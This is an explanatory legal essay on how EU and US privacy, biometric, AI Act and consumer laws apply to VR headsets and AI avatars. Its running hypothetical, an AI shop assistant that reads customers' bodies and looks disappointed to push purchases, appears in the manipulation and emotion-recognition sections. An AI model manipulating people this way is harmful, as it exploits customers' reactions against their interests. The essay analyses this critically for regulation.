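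The contract does not bind Meta itself. Meta (2025) lists the headset's position and the controllers' speed among the information it collects, and allows itself to use information from its VR products for purposes including adverts. That wording is broad enough to include movement. However, when Meta describes how it chooses adverts to show inside VR, it mentions people's profiles and activity, such as their use of apps, so the broad wording is not evidence that it targets adverts by movement.

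Meta's *Hand and Body Privacy Notice* (2025) describes processed hand and body data as "not unique to you", because many people could have the same estimated hand size. That is true of one measurement, but combining several can identify people, as height and arm length did for the *Beat Saber* players. Meta may also store body proportions and poses on its servers for up to a year, separating them from the user's account after 45 days. If the stored poses include enough movement, software might link them to the person again. Meta does not store these data this way for users in Illinois and Texas, which have strict biometric laws.

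Companies can also change what they collect after someone has paid for a headset. In February 2024, Meta emailed Quest owners to say it would start collecting "anonymized" data on hand, body and eye tracking, according to Android Authority's *Meta Quest headsets to start collecting 'anonymized' data after next update* (2024).

### One recording, two legal categories

The GDPR protects all personal data, but it gives extra protection to a few especially sensitive kinds. One is biometric data that a company processes to identify someone uniquely. A company may process this data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

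Suppose a social VR platform uses someone's head and hand movements to animate their avatar. The movements are personal data, but they probably don't get the extra protection because the platform isn't using them to identify anyone. If the platform runs the same recording through software to check whether a banned user has returned under a new name, the data does get the extra protection, because its purpose is now identification.

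This rule has a practical justification. If every recording that could identify someone counted as sensitive, almost every photograph and video would too, and ordinary multiplayer games would need explicit consent to show one player's movements to another. The rule's weakness is that an outsider can't tell a company's purpose from the data.

Sorrentino and López-Guzmán (2025), in *Rethinking privacy for avatars*, examined the privacy policies of Decentraland, Roblox, Epic Games and the avatar maker Ready Player Me. None of the policies included an explicit request for consent to collect biometric data. This omission would break the rule on biometric data only if the companies use such data to identify people, and the policies alone can't show whether they do.

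Lifelike avatars create another problem, because software could measure the wearer's face from the avatar's. Sorrentino and López-Guzmán argue that a platform could not claim users made this information public by displaying it. They cite a case that the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a person does not, by mentioning their sexual orientation at a public event, allow a social network to process other data about their orientation for advertising. By analogy, a user who shows an avatar to friends has not agreed to let a company analyse the avatar's face.

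Data outside the sensitive categories still has some protection. A company needs a legal reason to use it and can't freely reuse it for an incompatible purpose. People also have a right to stop companies profiling them for direct marketing. They could use this right against a personalised salesperson if they knew about the profiling. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

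### Inferred traits and biometric psychography

The GDPR also treats data about health, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation as sensitive, and this can include inferred information. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could count as processing data on sexual orientation. In 2024, it ruled that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine.

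These rulings suggest that a shop processes health data when it uses a customer's movements to label them as disabled, even if its software is often wrong. That would be sensible, since a false label can harm someone as much as a true one. But the court has not set a minimum accuracy, and some guesses may be too unreliable to reveal anything about a person.

Many useful inferences about a user fall outside protected categories such as health conditions and political opinions. One example is that the user gives in when the assistant looks disappointed. Brittan Heller described this gap with the term "biometric psychography" in *Watching Androids Dream of Electric Sheep* (2020). Heller argued that biometric laws focus on identifying people, although a user's account often already identifies them to an XR platform. Data from the body adds a record of how that person reacts.

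The concept helps explain why a ban on identification would leave the shop's software largely unchanged, but it would be harder to turn into law, because clicks, spoken requests and pauses while scrolling also reveal preferences. A law limited to bodily reactions would miss much of the best evidence of those preferences, and extending it to all reactions would make it apply to most of the internet.

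### Which EU AI rules now apply

The EU's AI Act regulates influence more directly. It took effect in stages, and in July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed some dates. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, the new law postponed some duties but also added two bans and withdrew no rule already in force, so it is misleading to say that the Act was delayed.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
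|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting certain vulnerabilities | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | In force since February 2025 |
| Duty to disclose that someone is dealing with an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to disclose emotion recognition | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated sound and images | In force; the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
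| Bans on AI systems for sexual images of children and of people who have not consented | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Most duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the maximum fine for breaking the disclosure rules is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

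### Would the manipulation ban stop the shop assistant?

An AI shop assistant might look disappointed whenever a customer who tends to give in puts a jacket back. The shop would break the main manipulation ban only if it met every condition in the table.

| Condition | The assistant selling a jacket |
|---|---|
| It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Arguable. The face is visible, but the shop chose it for its effect and hid the reason |
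| It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Doubtful. The customer still knows the price and can examine the jacket |
| It causes a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Possible to show for a group, but hard for one customer |
| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely for a jacket; more plausible for a loan or pension |

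Randomised tests by the shop could provide evidence that the assistant's expression affects purchases. If 12% of customers buy from the disappointed assistant and 10% from a cheerful one, about one in six purchases from the disappointed assistant happened because of its expression, assuming that the expression stopped nobody from buying. The tests would not identify which customers bought because of it.

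The jacket would probably fall outside the ban, mainly because of the harm condition. Under the Act's explanatory notes, in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, significant harm includes sufficiently important financial harm and harm that accumulates over time, and the company need not intend to cause it. If a trick costs a million people €5 each, the total is €5 million, but no individual loses much. The notes refer to harm to groups, so a court might add these losses together, or it might decide that each is too small to count.

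The notes are also relevant to the philosophers' dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden. They cover techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, so telling customers about the disappointed face would not automatically make it lawful. They name VR as a technology that gives an operator more control over what people perceive. But they exempt common and legitimate advertising that complies with other laws, without explaining where legitimate persuasion ends.

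That uncertainty is a common criticism of the ban. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed clearer definitions while the law was still a draft, and *Cognitive freedom and legal accountability* argues that the final wording is still too imprecise to hold companies accountable. The clearest examples of what the ban covers don't help much with avatars. Bird & Bird's *Neurotechnologies Under The AI Act* lists subliminal messages from the Commission's guidelines, but notes that many scientists doubt such messages work.

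A separate ban covers AI that exploits weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. If the shop's software learned to show the disappointed face mainly to older customers, this ban might fit better, although it also requires significant harm. The ban would not cover someone who is simply prone to guilt.

Older consumer law may therefore be more useful. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans certain practices that lead people into purchases they would not otherwise make, even without significant harm. The usual test is how an average consumer would react, which seems a poor fit for a trick aimed at one person. In 2021, the European Commission advised that the test for highly personalised practices could consider the person the company targeted, though courts do not have to follow that advice.

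### Emotion recognition and disclosure

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Its definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not depend on whether the data can identify someone. Facial movements can therefore count as biometric data even if a shop is not trying to identify the customer.

Elizalde Carranza notes in a paper on brain technologies that the ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A company generally may not use a VR training course to detect whether its staff are bored, nor may a school do so with its pupils. A virtual shop may infer a customer's emotions from their face if it tells them and follows data protection law. Employees and pupils find it harder to refuse than shoppers do, which is a reason to treat them differently.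 But the scientific doubts about reading emotions from faces apply equally in shops.

A company might argue that its software does not recognise emotions and only offers a discount when a user raises an eyebrow. The word "intentions" weakens this argument, because predicting that someone is about to leave without buying looks like inferring an intention. No court appears to have decided the point.

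From December 2027, emotion recognition systems will also face the Act's high-risk rules. These require automatic logs, which companies must generally keep for at least six months. The logs could give a regulator some of the evidence needed to investigate an avatar, but they may not record every expression the avatar could have used or why the software chose one.

Customers must already be told when they are talking to software. DLA Piper (2026) lists avatars among the systems covered by this duty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) place the duty on the provider, the company that supplies the AI system under its own name. The provider doesn't need to tell people if it is obvious that they are talking to software. The duty to disclose emotion recognition falls on the deployer, the business using the system.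 Both must provide the information no later than the first interaction.

This division leaves a gap on platforms where users build the worlds. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, and neither is a platform that only passes on other people's content. If a hobbyist connects an emotion-reading character to a virtual café, perhaps nobody has to tell visitors about the emotion recognition. The provider would still have to make sure visitors know the character is an AI.

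The disclosure required by the AI Act is also limited. The shop has to tell customers that a system is reading their emotions, but it does not have to tell them that the assistant looks disappointed because this expression sells more jackets to people like them.

### American biometric laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so protection depends heavily on where a person lives. The best-known biometric law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint, retina or iris scan, or scan of hand or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated collection from one person by the same method counts as a single violation.

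Head and hand movement is not on the law's list. A face scan used to build an avatar probably is, but Sorrentino and López-Guzmán point out that the law exempts photographs, so a court that treated an avatar as a photograph would exclude it.

California's law covers behaviour as well as anatomy, including patterns in how people walk. Sorrentino and López-Guzmán quote its original definition, which included characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity. Since 2023, the definition has covered characteristics that a company uses or intends to use to establish identity, so it now depends on purpose, much as the GDPR's does.

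Newer laws on neural data add little protection. Colorado and California added measurements of nervous-system activity to their privacy laws in 2024, but Colorado's law covers them only when they are used for identification, and California's excludes information inferred from non-neural data. Brain activity that a headset detects with electrodes might qualify in California, but an estimate of mental effort based on pupil size probably would not.

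Washington's My Health My Data Act, which took effect for most companies in 2024, comes closer to covering inferences. It includes health information that software derives from data unrelated to health. A game that used movement to infer that a player had a disability would probably need consent, and players could sue. The law would not cover an inference that a player is easily swayed by a shop assistant who looks disappointed.

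### Children's data

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the child's age. A revised rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, expanded the definition of personal information to include biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone automatically, such as gait patterns. Because the definition covers data that can be used this way, whatever the company's purpose, it might cover a child's VR movements even if nobody tries to identify the child. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

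Meta lets parents create accounts for children aged 10 to 12. These accounts can't use eye tracking or facial expressions and have no advertising ID, but parents can switch on hand and body tracking. The limits protect only children whose age the company knows, so a ten-year-old who borrows a parent's headset appears in the data as an adult. In September 2025, former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in VR, which Meta denied.

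In the EU, children can consent to online services for themselves at 16, or as young as 13 if their country allows it. The EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using profiling to choose adverts for users they know to be minors. An assistant that sells a shop's own jackets might not count as an advert under that law.

### Cases about avatars and headsets

In an early case about avatars, two players of the basketball video game *NBA 2K15* sued its publisher, Take-Two, under the Illinois law. The game let people create a personalised player by scanning their faces for about 15 minutes. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that the two could not sue in federal court because they had not shown a real risk of harm. Two years later, in a case about fingerprints at a theme park, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people can sue under the state law without showing any harm beyond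 the violation itself.

Other rulings have favoured companies that limit what they do with the data. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois court rejected claims about face and fingerprint recognition because users controlled the feature and the data stayed on their devices. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court decided that a numerical description of a face is not protected if it can't identify anyone. A headset maker could rely on both rulings if it processes faces on the device and sends apps only generic expressions. In response, plaintiffs could cite experiments in which such expressions identified most of a small group of users.

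The law still seems to influence companies. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle an Illinois case about recognising faces in photographs, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. These settlements probably explain why Meta treats body-tracking data from the two states differently.

No regulator appears to have penalised a company for an avatar that adapts to a customer's body, though regulators have acted on headsets for other reasons. Germany's competition authority challenged Meta's requirement that Quest owners have a Facebook account, and in 2022 Meta let them use a separate account instead. In the same year, the US Federal Trade Commission obtained $245 million from Epic Games over button designs in *Fortnite* that led players to buy things by accident. *Fortnite* is not a VR game, but the case is evidence that ordinary consumer law can apply to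 manipulative design.

### Labels, bans and duties of loyalty

The simplest proposal is better labelling. Rosenberg wants AI salespeople to look different from human ones and name their sponsor. This goes further than EU law, which requires disclosure that they are AI. Labels help people who would prefer to avoid such characters, but may do little for those who keep talking to them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy. Most participants believed the labels, but the labelled messages were about as persuasive as the unlabelled ones. Similarly, learning that the chatbot in the heart-rate experiment was sensing their bodies made little difference to how much people's opinions moved.

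A more specific label might work better, such as a notice that a shop used customers' data to choose its assistant's face. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses to make a similar disclosure when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Customers who saw the notice might ask a friend to visit the same shop and compare. Nobody has tested whether such a notice would reduce the avatar's influence.

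Bans would not depend on customers reacting to a notice. Rosenberg would ban real-time loops that make AI agents more persuasive, and would also forbid conversational agents from copying a user's face, voice or gestures. The ban on copying would stop a shop from blending a customer's features into its assistant, but without an exception it could also outlaw the talking older self that made people feel more connected to their future. The ban on loops could likewise outlaw helpful virtual trainers, therapists and tutors.

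A narrower ban could forbid companies from using gaze, facial expressions, posture or heart rate to choose how a virtual character sells something. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on persuasion, because an inspector could check which data the sales software receives without judging whether its words are manipulative. The ban would also prevent a virtual shop assistant from explaining a product again because a customer looks confused, but the customer could still ask for another explanation.

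One argument against even this ban is that there is little evidence of harm. No published experiment has shown that an avatar sells more by responding to a customer's bodily reactions, and a shop could still adapt its avatar to what customers say and have bought before, which may well be more useful to it. But the ban would cost companies little now, because the full system does not appear to be on sale, and a ban would be much harder to introduce once businesses depended on the system.

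Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a broader rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). Companies that people trust with their data would be barred from using it against those people's interests, somewhat as a lawyer must not use a client's secrets against the client. This rule could cover techniques not yet invented, and it suits headsets because users can't avoid handing over data about their movements.

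In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the related idea that companies should have a legal duty of loyalty to their users. They argued that a company whose profits depend on advertising can't easily meet that duty when its directors also owe duties to shareholders. Courts would also have to decide what is in a user's interest, and people disagree about this, for example over whether an expensive jacket is a good purchase.

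A duty of loyalty makes more sense for the headset's maker than for a shop. Customers know that a shop assistant works for the shop, but they let the headset track their eyes so that it can render images. A loyalty rule could stop the maker from passing that data to a salesperson, or from using it to sell something itself, without requiring a court to decide whether the customer needed the product.
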